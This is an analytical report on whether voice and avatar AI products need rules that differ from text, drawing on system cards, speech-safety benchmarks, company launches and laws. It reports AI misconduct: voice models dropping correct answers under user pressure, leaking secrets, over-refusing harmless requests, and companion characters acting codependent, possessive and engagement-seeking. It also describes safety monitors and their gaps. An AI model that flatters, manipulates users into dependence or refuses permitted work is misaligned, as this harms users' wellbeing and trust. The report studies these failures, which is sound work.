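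Participants then rated the "therapeutic alliance", the working bond between a client and a therapist. Voice produced a stronger alliance than text, by 0.56 standard deviations. Because only 30 people took part, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Limbic has a commercial interest in the result.

If the finding holds, the case for separate defaults becomes harder to judge. Therapists want a strong alliance because it helps people come back and talk about difficult things, but a companion app could use the same bond to keep a lonely subscriber paying. Limbic's measure doesn't distinguish between these uses, and a couple of short conversations can't show whether a bond that forms faster in speech also lasts longer or becomes harder to leave. Heyselaar cites a three-week chatbot study in which people's ratings of intimacy fell each time, which is a reason not to assume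 that it does.

### The Future You comparison

The closest comparison for avatars is the Future You trial, in which text, voice and avatar versions of a person's older self had similar effects. Its main purpose was to make people feel more connected to their future, so it measured something different from dependence on a chatbot.

The trial divided only about 90 people among the three versions and a control group, leaving 22 or 23 in each. With groups that small, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which most psychologists would call large. If the avatar had been better than text by 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would have missed the difference about three times out of four. The result is therefore compatible with a face making no difference or making a commercially valuable one.

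So the Future You result supports neither the claim that one set of rules is enough for avatars nor the case for stricter rules. To detect a difference of 0.4 reliably, a trial would need groups about as large as those in the MIT shopping trial. To measure attachment, it would also have to last much longer than one conversation, and it should include people who already feel close to an avatar, since they are the people a stricter rule would be meant to protect.

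### A comparison with other people

Comparing text, voice and avatar systems leaves out the alternative that matters most to a lonely person, which is talking to another person. In a preregistered study published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared repeated daily conversations with a highly supportive chatbot to those with a randomly chosen human peer. The stranger helped more with loneliness, according to the headline of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

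The study didn't compare media, so it can't show whether a voice would have narrowed the gap. It still matters for what a spec should require, because a developer could make a chatbot warmer, faster and more expressive and still leave its users lonelier than a text exchange with a stranger would. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is aimed at that problem, and it makes as much sense for users who type as for those who talk.

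## Tests of whether safety training carries over to speech

A company can rely on one spec for text and speech only if its models follow the spec in both. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties makes no exception for voice, but a model that learned the rule mostly from typed examples might break it in speech even if it follows it in text.

To test whether safety training carries over to speech, a company needs spoken prompts and a way to grade the replies. It can run an existing written test through text-to-speech software, which is cheap and gives matching typed and spoken versions of every prompt. It can also use recordings of real users, who mumble, cry and change their minds mid-sentence. It can grade a transcript of each reply or the audio itself. Most testers grade transcripts so they can reuse graders built for text.

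### Written tests read aloud

For the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech, played them to the model, and graded transcripts of the answers with the classifier it already used for text. The scores below show the share of answers that passed.

| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe replies (main results) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoided refusing harmless requests (main results) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
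| Avoided unsafe replies (appendix) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoided refusing harmless requests (appendix) | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the appendix scores are higher, but the text and audio scores are within two points of each other in every row. It concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to speech. Because the prompts were the same in both forms, the similar scores are good evidence for that conclusion, at least for refusals and for this model.

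OpenAI's tests with synthetic speech are weaker evidence about how the model behaved in everyday use. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic prompts may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. It also saw anecdotal signs that poor audio, noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe. The safety training may have carried over less well to people shouting in noisy places than to a calm synthetic voice with no background noise.

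### Real users and synthetic prompts

OpenAI built two new tests for its *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026). One used recordings of voice conversations that people had agreed to share. The other used prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model behind advanced voice mode. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real users, older model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, older model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
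|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than the older model on synthetic prompts but worse on prompts from real users, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI notes that this fall is not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but a standard calculation that treats the two models' results as independent suggests there were fewer than about 270, because a fall of that size would have been significant in a larger test. A test that small can't rule out a real decline. If the decline is real, failures on the real-user prompts rose by half, from 12 in 100 to 18.

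OpenAI chose both sets of prompts to be hard, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18 percent of lonely users get a bad reply. It built the real-user test around cases that its older voice models had handled imperfectly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage against GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1 still scored lower than the older model on emotional reliance, so the result is a little more worrying than the size of the fall suggests.

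OpenAI attributes the disagreement to the synthetic prompts containing clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model. A model that responds well when a synthetic user asks whether to drop all their friends could easily miss the risk when a real user, after talking to it every night for a month, mentions having skipped a birthday party. Since attachment usually builds slowly, the real-user score is probably the better guide to emotional reliance. GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, scored 0.78 on that measure, the same as its predecessor.

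OpenAI ran these tests with delegation switched on, as in the released product. Some of the safe answers may therefore result more from the text model working in the background than from the voice model's training.

Neither test compares speech with text. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an updated text model scored 0.976 on emotional reliance and 0.926 on mental health. These scores can't be fairly compared with the voice scores, because OpenAI built the text test from different prompts, around the failures of different models. An earlier version of the same text model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance, so the choice of model and prompts can change a score by more than the gap between 0.976 and the voice score of 0.82. OpenAI could make a fair comparison by giving a text model the existing transcripts of the real-user recordings.

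### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI describes the real-user test in one sentence, saying that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response. This doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript, or whether the grader had access to the audio of the reply.

Suppose a user says, "I should go, my sister's at the door," and the model answers, "Okay. Have a lovely evening." If the model says this brightly, the call ends. But it could also leave a long silence, sigh, and say the same words in a falling voice, making the user feel guilty for leaving. A grader given only the words would have to score both replies the same.

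The user's tone is lost too. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes a case in which a speaker asks how long something will take, once fearfully and once excitedly. A baseline model gave essentially the same estimate both times, which looks fine in a transcript. A model trained to respond to vocal cues reassured the frightened speaker and offered a way out.

Transcripts can also get the words wrong. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made 24,000 unsafe variants of 100 safe spoken dialogues, each with a single unsafe turn, and had AI judges rate the dialogues for safety from 0 to 1. They measured a judge's sensitivity by how far its average rating dropped from the safe originals to the unsafe variants, at the severity level where that drop was smallest. A text-only judge scored 0.457 with exact transcripts but only 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition program.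 Whisper got about 2 percent of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Often only a few words make a sentence dangerous, so a small transcription error can remove the words the judge needs to detect the danger.

Having a model judge the audio is not yet an easy fix. None of the six audio models that Ivry and Watanabe tested as judges scored as high as 0.457, whatever the input. One did best from sound alone, while another did much worse from sound alone than from a transcript. People who could hear and read a sample of the dialogues recognised about 97 percent of the unsafe ones, though they also flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. For now, a company checking whether its model sounds manipulative probably needs people to listen to some of the recordings.

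### The same request, typed and spoken

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, made a more direct comparison by giving models the same requests as text and as speech, in English and Chinese. Refusals of plainly harmful requests carried over well to speech, as they had for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5 percent of these requests in English text and 92.1 percent in clear English speech.

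Other behaviour carried over less well. In one set of questions, two people had identical qualifications and differed only in a stated trait such as sex, so the fair answer was to favour neither. Google's Gemini models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points less often in speech than in text. The largest gap was in protecting secrets such as account numbers and passwords for software. Gemini 3 Pro repeated or passed on the secret in 24 percent of typed cases and 78 percent of spoken ones. Several open models leaked slightly fewer secrets in speech than in text, but they leaked most of them in both.

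Wang and colleagues count any repetition of a secret as a leak. This is strict, since someone who dictates an account number may want to hear it read back. But they applied the same standard to text, so the strictness doesn't explain Gemini's gap between text and speech. Reading a number aloud is also riskier than displaying it if other people are in the room.

Speech seems to make models give in to users more easily. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) asked three models or model families maths and ethics questions, then had the user doubt the answer or suggest a wrong one. The models abandoned correct answers 14 percent of the time when everything was typed, about 18 percent when either the question or the user's remark was spoken, and 42 percent when both were. One weak model raises these averages, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a large increase, from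 4 percent to 21 percent.

The models weren't simply more agreeable in speech, because they also became less likely to accept corrections when the user was right (23 percent, against 31 percent in text). Yao and colleagues suggest that the models may also have understood the question less well when they had only heard it. If so, a rule against flattery would address only part of the problem.

Accuracy also matters to a spec, because a voice model can't be honest about a subject when it doesn't know it is wrong. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the best text models averaged 54.0 percent on a set of hard questions, while voice models averaged 11.3 percent. On competition maths, GPT-5 scored 74.8 percent in text and OpenAI's real-time voice model scored 6.1 percent. These were different models, and the voice models had to answer quickly, so the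 gap reflects the products available in 2025 more than the effect of speech itself. Delegation is meant to narrow the gap, but realistic audio conditions can widen it. In *τ-Voice* (2026), voice agents completed 42 to 68 percent of customer tasks with clean audio, but only 29 to 43 percent with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5 in text.

The form of the reply seems to affect safety less than the form of the question. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave harmful spoken requests to models that could also see through the user's camera, and compared their written and spoken replies. For five of the six models that could produce both, the share of unsafe replies differed by less than one percentage point. The sixth gave unsafe replies 66 percent of the time in text and 73 percent in speech. But all six answered most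 of the harmful requests unsafely, so they had little safety training to carry over.

A model can also be too cautious in speech. A request for the quickest way to kill them all sounds alarming, unless hens clucking in the background make it clear that the speaker is a farmer. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests that sound harmful until the listener takes in the background noise. The models wrongly refused between 18 and 66 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused 43 percent. OpenAI's 2024 method would have missed this problem because written tests read aloud have no background noise.

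### The same words from a different speaker

A voice carries information about the speaker that a typed message usually doesn't. A model should ignore some of it, such as an accent when someone asks for career advice, and act on some of it, such as a child's voice when the question is about power tools.

The evidence on accents is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from many countries and found no difference in its safety behaviour. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, put spoken multiple-choice questions to nine models and found that accent and gender made little difference, while the language and the order of the options mattered more. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a speaker's accent makes a model's answers vaguer or more half-hearted.

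Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to ask three models the same open-ended advice questions in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each. An AI judge rated the answers to the Eastern European woman's voice least helpful, at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman's. The answers were equally polite. Across all three models, accent had no significant effect on the AI judge's ratings. However, 18 human raters who compared answers directly found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to American ones.

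There was only one voice for each accent and gender, so the cause could be something about the individual speakers. Nearly all the poor answers also came from two of the three models, and the strongest model produced only four. Still, the result shows how a voice product could treat people unequally without giving any rude or unsafe replies, and a safety test that counts refusals would miss this.

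Models had much more trouble when the right response depended on the speaker's voice. In another part of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues used requests that would be harmless from a sober adult, such as how to drill holes in a wall. They changed only the voice, and reminded the models that the speaker and the delivery might matter. For each cue, the table shows how often the speech model that did best on it mentioned the cue and then gave a warning or declined. For comparison, the researchers gave three text models the same request with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child", and took the safest result.

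| What the voice revealed | Best speech model | Text models told in writing |
|---|---|---|
| A child | 49% | 93% |
| Agitation or anger | 20% | 89% |
| Slurred speech | 76% | 100% |

GPT-4o's audio model answered all the children's requests as if an adult had asked. The strongest speech models could usually identify the cue when asked directly, so in most cases they could hear that the speaker was a child but didn't act on it. Recordings of human speakers produced similar results for the cues the researchers rechecked, including emotion. Han and colleagues also found that the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was no more careful with children's voices than with adults'.

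The scoring probably makes the speech models look somewhat worse than they are. A model got credit only if it mentioned the cue, so one that suggested finding a grown-up to help without mentioning the cue would have scored nothing. OpenAI's 2025 guideline against unprompted personal comments arguably supports leaving the cue unmentioned, since few people want a machine to tell them they sound drunk. The scoring can't explain GPT-4o's result, though, because its answers went straight to the drilling instructions.

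Better training seems able to fix at least some of this. The model in *ParaBridge* recognised child speakers and steered them towards supervised or age-appropriate alternatives, whereas the baseline model gave them instructions. Yao and colleagues trained three audio models on 5,000 examples, which made them less likely to abandon correct answers. A developer could therefore keep a single principle about protecting children and still need to train the model separately to apply it in speech, using recordings of children.

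## How companies have released and guarded voice and avatar products

A company that can't rely on its voice model to respond properly to a child's voice can train the model further, keep children away from it, add protections around it, or delay the release. The choices companies have made since 2023 are evidence of what they thought voice and avatar products needed beyond their existing rules for text.

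### The dispute over "Sky"

OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT in September 2023, with five voices to choose from. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), casting directors had called for actors that May and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. OpenAI's criteria included "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and a warm, charismatic tone, and actors auditioned with a script that included conversations about a user's day. OpenAI was looking for these qualities a year before it published its first Model Spec.

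On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and demonstrated a voice mode that handled interruptions and adapted to the user's tone. The model took 320 milliseconds to answer on average, not much longer than people take in conversation. One of the five existing voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI that a man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI stopped using Sky six days after the demonstration.

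OpenAI says its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited Johansson in September 2023 to become a sixth voice, and she declined. He asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. According to Xataka On, Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that he would pursue a voice so like hers, and that her close friends couldn't tell the two voices apart. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast a different actress before approaching Johansson and never meant Sky to resemble her, Fortune (2024) reported.

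OpenAI's dates are consistent with Altman's reply, since the company chose its five actors months before it first contacted Johansson. The dates don't show whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the resemblance and welcomed it. But Altman's second request suggests he still thought Johansson's voice would suit the product.

The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice concerned the rights of the person whose voice a machine seems to copy, and had little to do with the effect on listeners. OpenAI's stated principle was that AI voices shouldn't deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice. If anything, some listeners lost out when OpenAI stopped offering Sky, because it had been available for eight months and OpenAI's later survey of heavy users suggested that people can get used to a voice.

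### A delay with two explanations

OpenAI planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June 2024. On 25 June it postponed this by a month and said that the release to all paying users would have to wait until the autumn, 9to5Google (2024) reported. Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reasons: it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time.

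Outsiders can't tell how much of the month's delay went on safety work and how much on preparing the servers. The *GPT-4o System Card* gives the safety explanation some support. More than 100 external testers worked on GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June, and they tried the voice in the iPhone app only in the last phase. They were still testing, or had only just finished, when the original release date arrived. But OpenAI would have had to wait anyway if its servers weren't ready, and a company in that position has an obvious reason to mention safety first.

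### What OpenAI warned about in August 2024

In the system card, OpenAI listed six risks of speech and what it had done about each: copying someone's voice, identifying speakers, reproducing copyrighted audio, guessing people's traits from their voices, saying things the text rules already prohibited, and erotic or violent speech. One blunt protection was telling the model not to sing at all, which was meant to keep the first limited release from reproducing songs.

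OpenAI left emotional reliance off the list and discussed it later in the card, among broader effects on society. It warned that a human-like voice could lead people to attribute human qualities to the model and to trust it too much. Early testers had told the model things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed benign but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It also wondered whether talking to a model they can interrupt at any time might affect people's manners with each other.

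When casting, OpenAI had looked for voices that inspire trust, but fifteen months later it warned that a human-like voice might lead users to trust it too much. It kept the four voices that remained after Sky's removal and announced further research into reliance, but it did not announce a rule about how warm a voice should be.

OpenAI's formal risk ratings gave it no reason to be stricter about speech either. It rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as a low risk in voice and a medium risk in text, though the text rating only just crossed the threshold. But some external testers got the model to repeat false information aloud, and worried that this information would be more persuasive if the model spoke with feeling.

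### More expressive voices

OpenAI's next big change, an upgrade to advanced voice mode on 7 June 2025, gave the voice more feeling. It came three months after the company and MIT had published their research on attachment. In its release notes, OpenAI listed known faults, such as unexpected changes of pitch and occasional sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music, but didn't mention attachment or any new protection against it. The rule on real-world ties followed in October and covered typed conversations as well.

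OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026. By then, according to the company, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with the older voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live, both overall and for its turn-taking and naturalness. Those qualities are reasonable to want in a voice, but they might also make it harder to stop talking to. Dependence takes longer than ten minutes to develop, so a test this short can show that people like a voice but not whether they would come to depend on it.

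OpenAI did look for that drawback in other tests. Its testers started with a version of GPT-Live that had no safety training, to see where it went wrong, and tested again twice as OpenAI improved the protections. The early results led the company to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice imitation needed less work because the model already followed OpenAI's policy. In 2024 the company had put most of its voice-specific effort into whose voice the model used or recognised, and had left attachment for later study. Two years later, attachment was among its main priorities for training and testing. OpenAI reported that later rounds had confirmed its fixes were robust. That is less certain for attachment than for self-harm, because GPT-Live-1 scored lower on emotional reliance with real users' prompts.

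In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can set its tone, pace and conversational style in their instructions. The examples in OpenAI's announcement are mostly practical, such as restaurant bookings, customer support and language lessons. The developer of a companion app could use the same controls to give the model a tender tone that OpenAI doesn't use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's root rules would still apply, but its tests of ChatGPT's own voices can't show how well the model follows those rules when a developer has told it to sound infatuated.

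The price may discourage some of this for now. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for the voice, so a user who talked to a companion for two hours every night would cost the developer $180 a month, not counting any other models. A developer that charged a flat subscription would lose money on the users most likely to be dependent, while one that charged by the minute could profit from them.

### How OpenAI's safeguards work

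OpenAI applies protections before, during and after a conversation. For example, a parent who has linked their account to their teenager's can turn off ChatGPT's voice mode. This control is specific to voice, so the parent can presumably block spoken conversations while still allowing typed ones.

If voice is available, the teenager chooses one of nine preset voices. OpenAI has explained in most detail how it kept GPT-4o to its presets. It trained the model on replies spoken in the selected voice and added a classifier that checked the audio as the model produced it. If the voice stopped matching the selected one, the classifier blocked the output and the conversation ended. OpenAI did this because the model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice in testing.

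The classifier caught every meaningful change of voice in OpenAI's tests, and about one in 25 of its alarms in English was false. False alarms could make up a larger share of alarms in everyday use, because the model rarely departs from the right voice. OpenAI also acknowledged disconnecting more conversations than necessary in other languages. It has announced safeguards against imitating real people for GPT-Live, but has described them in less detail.

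Suppose the teenager plays a recording of a classmate and asks who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by the sound of their voice, and it refused in 98 percent of tests. It could still name a speaker who gave their own name in the recording, or recognise a famous quotation. OpenAI also trained the model not to guess how intelligent someone is from their speech, and to be tentative when asked about an accent.

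While the model is talking, other software checks what both it and the user say. In GPT-4o's voice mode, a moderation classifier read transcripts of both sides and blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. With GPT-Live, OpenAI's system can also steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or put support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation.

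A company that is willing to make users wait can check a typed reply before they see any of it. A full-duplex model speaks more or less as it composes, so the user may hear part of a bad sentence before it can be stopped. At the pace of Chaiken's actor, a two-second check lets through four or five words, which is enough for "Don't tell your mother."

Ending a call also has drawbacks that blocking a typed reply doesn't. OpenAI's monitors can cut off a call when someone is trying to get instructions for a weapon, which makes sense, but a person who has just admitted to feeling suicidal might feel hung up on. OpenAI seems to have considered this, because it adapted its self-harm support for voice, including the offer of a crisis helpline. It hasn't specified how the system chooses between continuing, handing over to a helpline and ending the call. If the user is a teenager with a linked parent,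 OpenAI may also notify the parent when it detects signs of possible self-harm.

The remaining protections apply after the conversation. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has embedded SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can detect, in supported audio from GPT-Live. It also offers a public tool for checking files. This helps someone who receives a suspicious recording, but not the teenager, who already knows the voice is ChatGPT's. It would also be little use to someone who answers a call from a developer's voice agent and has to judge on the spot whether the caller is human.

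OpenAI also began longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance after the launch. This suits a harm that builds up over weeks better than checking individual sentences does. OpenAI didn't announce how much reliance it would tolerate before changing the voice, so it committed to collecting evidence but not to any particular response.

Most of these protections would miss a tender reply to a user in love if its words were acceptable and only its tone was wrong.

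| Protection | What it examines | Could it catch a seductive tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice classifier (GPT-4o) | Sound | Only if the model switched to a different voice |
| Moderation classifier (GPT-4o) | Transcripts | No |
| Live checks (GPT-Live) | Both sides of the conversation; OpenAI doesn't specify whether as sound or text | Unclear |
| Parental control | Nothing; it turns voice on or off | No, but it can prevent the conversation |
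| Watermark | Audio files | No |
| Monitoring of emotional reliance | Patterns after launch | Perhaps, through its effects on users |

OpenAI relies mainly on training, and therefore on the spec, to control tone. But most of what it has added for voice since 2024 has been safeguards and tests. Its few rules of conduct specific to speech, such as not identifying speakers, mostly concern consent and privacy.

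### The exception for erotica

OpenAI has treated speech differently from text on one subject, erotic and violent content. In the 2024 system card, it reasoned that such speech might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text, and so restricted it. The moderation classifier checked a transcript of the user's request and blocked the reply if the user had asked for such content. OpenAI's reasoning is plausible, but it was a judgement, as the company cited no experiment showing that speech makes this content more harmful.

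In March 2026, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have allowed lewd typed conversations but no explicit audio, images or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A spokesperson described the permitted content as smut rather than pornography. An adult could have read a love scene that ChatGPT would have refused to perform aloud. That is very close to a principle that differs by modality, though the plan separated text from all other formats rather than singling out voice.

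OpenAI then put the whole mode on indefinite hold. TechSpot reported that the company said it was refocusing on other products, which was also its reason for closing its video app, Sora. OpenAI's own council on wellbeing and AI appears to have opposed the mode, so caution may have contributed, but OpenAI didn't give that as the reason. The plan is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to draw such a line, but weaker evidence that it will.

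### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's voice product is less ambitious. Claude's voice mode ran only on Haiku, the company's fastest and simplest model, until July 2026, when Anthropic added Opus and Sonnet, the more powerful models people already used in text chat. A voice conversation now starts on whichever model the user last chose for typing, and people can switch between typing and talking in the same chat, according to MacRumors' *Claude Voice Mode Gains Opus and Sonnet Model Support*. Anthropic's newest model, Fable, was not yet available in voice.

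This arrangement makes separate principles awkward. If Claude could play a jealous lover in text but not in speech, a user could start the scene by typing, then tap a button to talk, and the rules would change partway through. Separate defaults would cause less trouble, since people expect shorter replies when they switch to listening.

Claude's character may not come through in its spoken delivery, even though voice mode uses the same models as text. Opus and Sonnet were text models first, so voice mode is probably a cascaded system, with the limits of such systems.

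Claude also waits for the user to finish speaking before it responds. *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models* (Kobsik, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-Live's full-duplex design and seems to group Google's Gemini Live, which works only on smartphones, with Claude as turn-based. Kobsik found that both OpenAI's and Google's products felt more natural than Claude, and credited their better speech processing. If that grouping is right, a company can make a voice feel considerably more human without a full-duplex model, and a rule aimed only at full-duplex systems would miss some of the voices it was meant to cover.

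Claude's plainer voice looks more like the result of a different view of what voice is for than a decision to protect people from a warm one. It can look like restraint because, for example, Claude can't murmur "mhmm" while someone describes a plan to stop taking medication. But neither account of the July update mentions safety as a reason for the turn-based design, and a company that wants to offer its best text models in speech has good technical reasons to build it that way. Anthropic focused on languages and on connections to tools such as Gmail, and Claude was the only one of the three that could write and save an email from a spoken conversation.

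### xAI's animated companions

In mid-July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added two animated characters to its chatbot Grok, as Olson reported in *‘Oh, Ani!’* (2025). Ani was a flirtatious young woman in the style of Japanese animation, and Bad Rudy was a foul-mouthed red panda. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that xAI's instructions described Ani as "codependent" and told the character to be explicit and to initiate. Users unlocked more sexual content as they progressed through levels of conversation, including the ability to strip Ani down to lingerie, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*.

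Grok was open at the time to anyone over 11, MediaPost reported, but xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission for anyone under 18. IBTimes UK reported that some users found Ani stayed active even in the app's kids mode.

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. By then, the app was rated 13+ in Apple's store. Users who said they were under 18 got only a basic chat, a story time, a trivia game and one companion, a milder panda called Good Rudi. Users who gave an adult's date of birth got every feature, and the website didn't ask for an age.

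The most revealing failure was Good Rudi, a character that, after long conversations, began to answer teenagers' accounts in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content. OpenAI's 2024 voice classifier was built to catch this kind of voice change, and OpenAI had tested it on clips in which the model slipped into another preset voice. A check on transcripts can catch this kind of sexual content. Existing safeguards could therefore have stopped much of what the testers found, without any new principle for avatars.

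The testers also documented ways of keeping users engaged. Companions sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios, and users who kept up a "streak" of regular contact unlocked clothing for the character. Companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed at once. xAI charged for full access, which gave it a reason to encourage frequent use.

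It is hard to say how much the animated face contributed. Ani differs from ordinary Grok in its instructions, rewards and voice as well as its appearance, and Common Sense Media was looking for failures and didn't try to measure how often they occurred or separate their causes. Some of the features don't need a face or a voice, since a notification on a locked phone is just text. A typed character instructed to be codependent would also break OpenAI's rule on real-world ties as plainly as Ani would. The companions are therefore a strong argument for having and enforcing such a rule, but a much weaker one for a separate avatar rule. There is still some difference between the forms, because an avatar can show a character undressing as a reward and a text model can only describe it.

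The company now trades as SpaceXSI, the name in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Its larger rivals had mostly avoided sexual chatbots before Ani appeared, which The New York Times attributes to reputational and regulatory risk. Companies that avoid these products because of such risks might behave much like companies that object on principle, but could start offering them if the risks changed.

### Age limits at Character.AI and Meta

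Character.AI lets people create a character with an avatar and voice, and talk to it through text, voice messages or calls. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gave the service's minimum age as 13 in its guide *Character.AI*. In Wales the minimum is 16, but Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily make one up.

In October 2024, the family of Setzer, a young user who had died, filed a wrongful death lawsuit against Character.AI. The same day, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, after several more lawsuits, it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit over time. It also announced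 a new age-checking system, Fortune (2025) reported.

Character.AI stopped teenagers from having typed conversations with its characters, and presumably calls too, but still let them use the characters to make videos, stories and streams, which offer far more to see and hear than typed chat. The company evidently thought the danger lay in an open-ended relationship with a character rather than in the character's voice or face.

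Meta also restricted access by age. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers around the world would lose access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with different personalities, until it had built a new version with parental controls. Adults kept their access. Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) notes that Meta had already previewed a control that would let parents turn off private chats with the characters. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out that the announcement came days before a trial against Meta was due to start in New Mexico.

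In October 2026 Meta added parental supervision to its standalone Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations. This leaves teenagers some privacy, which is probably right, but a parent who sees that a child asked about loneliness can't tell whether the reply was kind or seductive.

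The timing makes these companies' motives hard to judge. Character.AI acted on the day of a lawsuit and Meta shortly before a trial, so both may have been limiting their legal exposure. They may also have been working on the changes for months, since age-checking systems and new product versions take time to build. The protection for teenagers is the same in either case, but it is less likely to last if the companies introduced it because of legal pressure.

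App stores can impose limits developers didn't choose. Apple will require an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027 for AI companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The rule depends on whether an app offers these interactions, so a text-only girlfriend app should get the same rating as one with a talking avatar.

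## Which laws treat voice, faces and text differently

Lawmakers who worry about users' attachment to AI have mostly written rules that cover text, voice and avatars alike. California, New York and China regulate companion products by what they do for the user, so providers have nearly the same legal duties for a typed companion as for an animated one. Laws that single out a voice or a face deal mainly with other problems, such as impersonation, unwanted calls and software that reads emotions from people's bodies.

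### Rules tied to a voice or a face

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Goodwin's *FCC confirms AI-generated robocall voices are artificial under the TCPA* (2024) notes that Congress never defined "artificial". On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the phrase covers AI-generated human voices, so telemarketers need written consent to call with one. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024), this holds even if a live agent controls the voice and appears to be speaking.

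After a 2024 FCC ruling, robocalls can still use AI voices if the caller follows the rules for other artificial voices, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains, although the FCC (2024) announced that it had made them "illegal". The FCC was responding to voice-cloning scams against families and to calls, described in Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which an imitation of Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Both deceptions relied heavily on the voice, but the FCC also had little choice about limiting its ruling to voices, because it was interpreting a phrase about them that Congress had written decades earlier. The ruling doesn't require consent for text written by AI, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) notes, though other telephone rules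 restrict some mass texting.

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Biometric data come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. DATUREX's *Recital 18*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists sadness as an emotion but counts pain and fatigue as physical states, which fall outside the definition.

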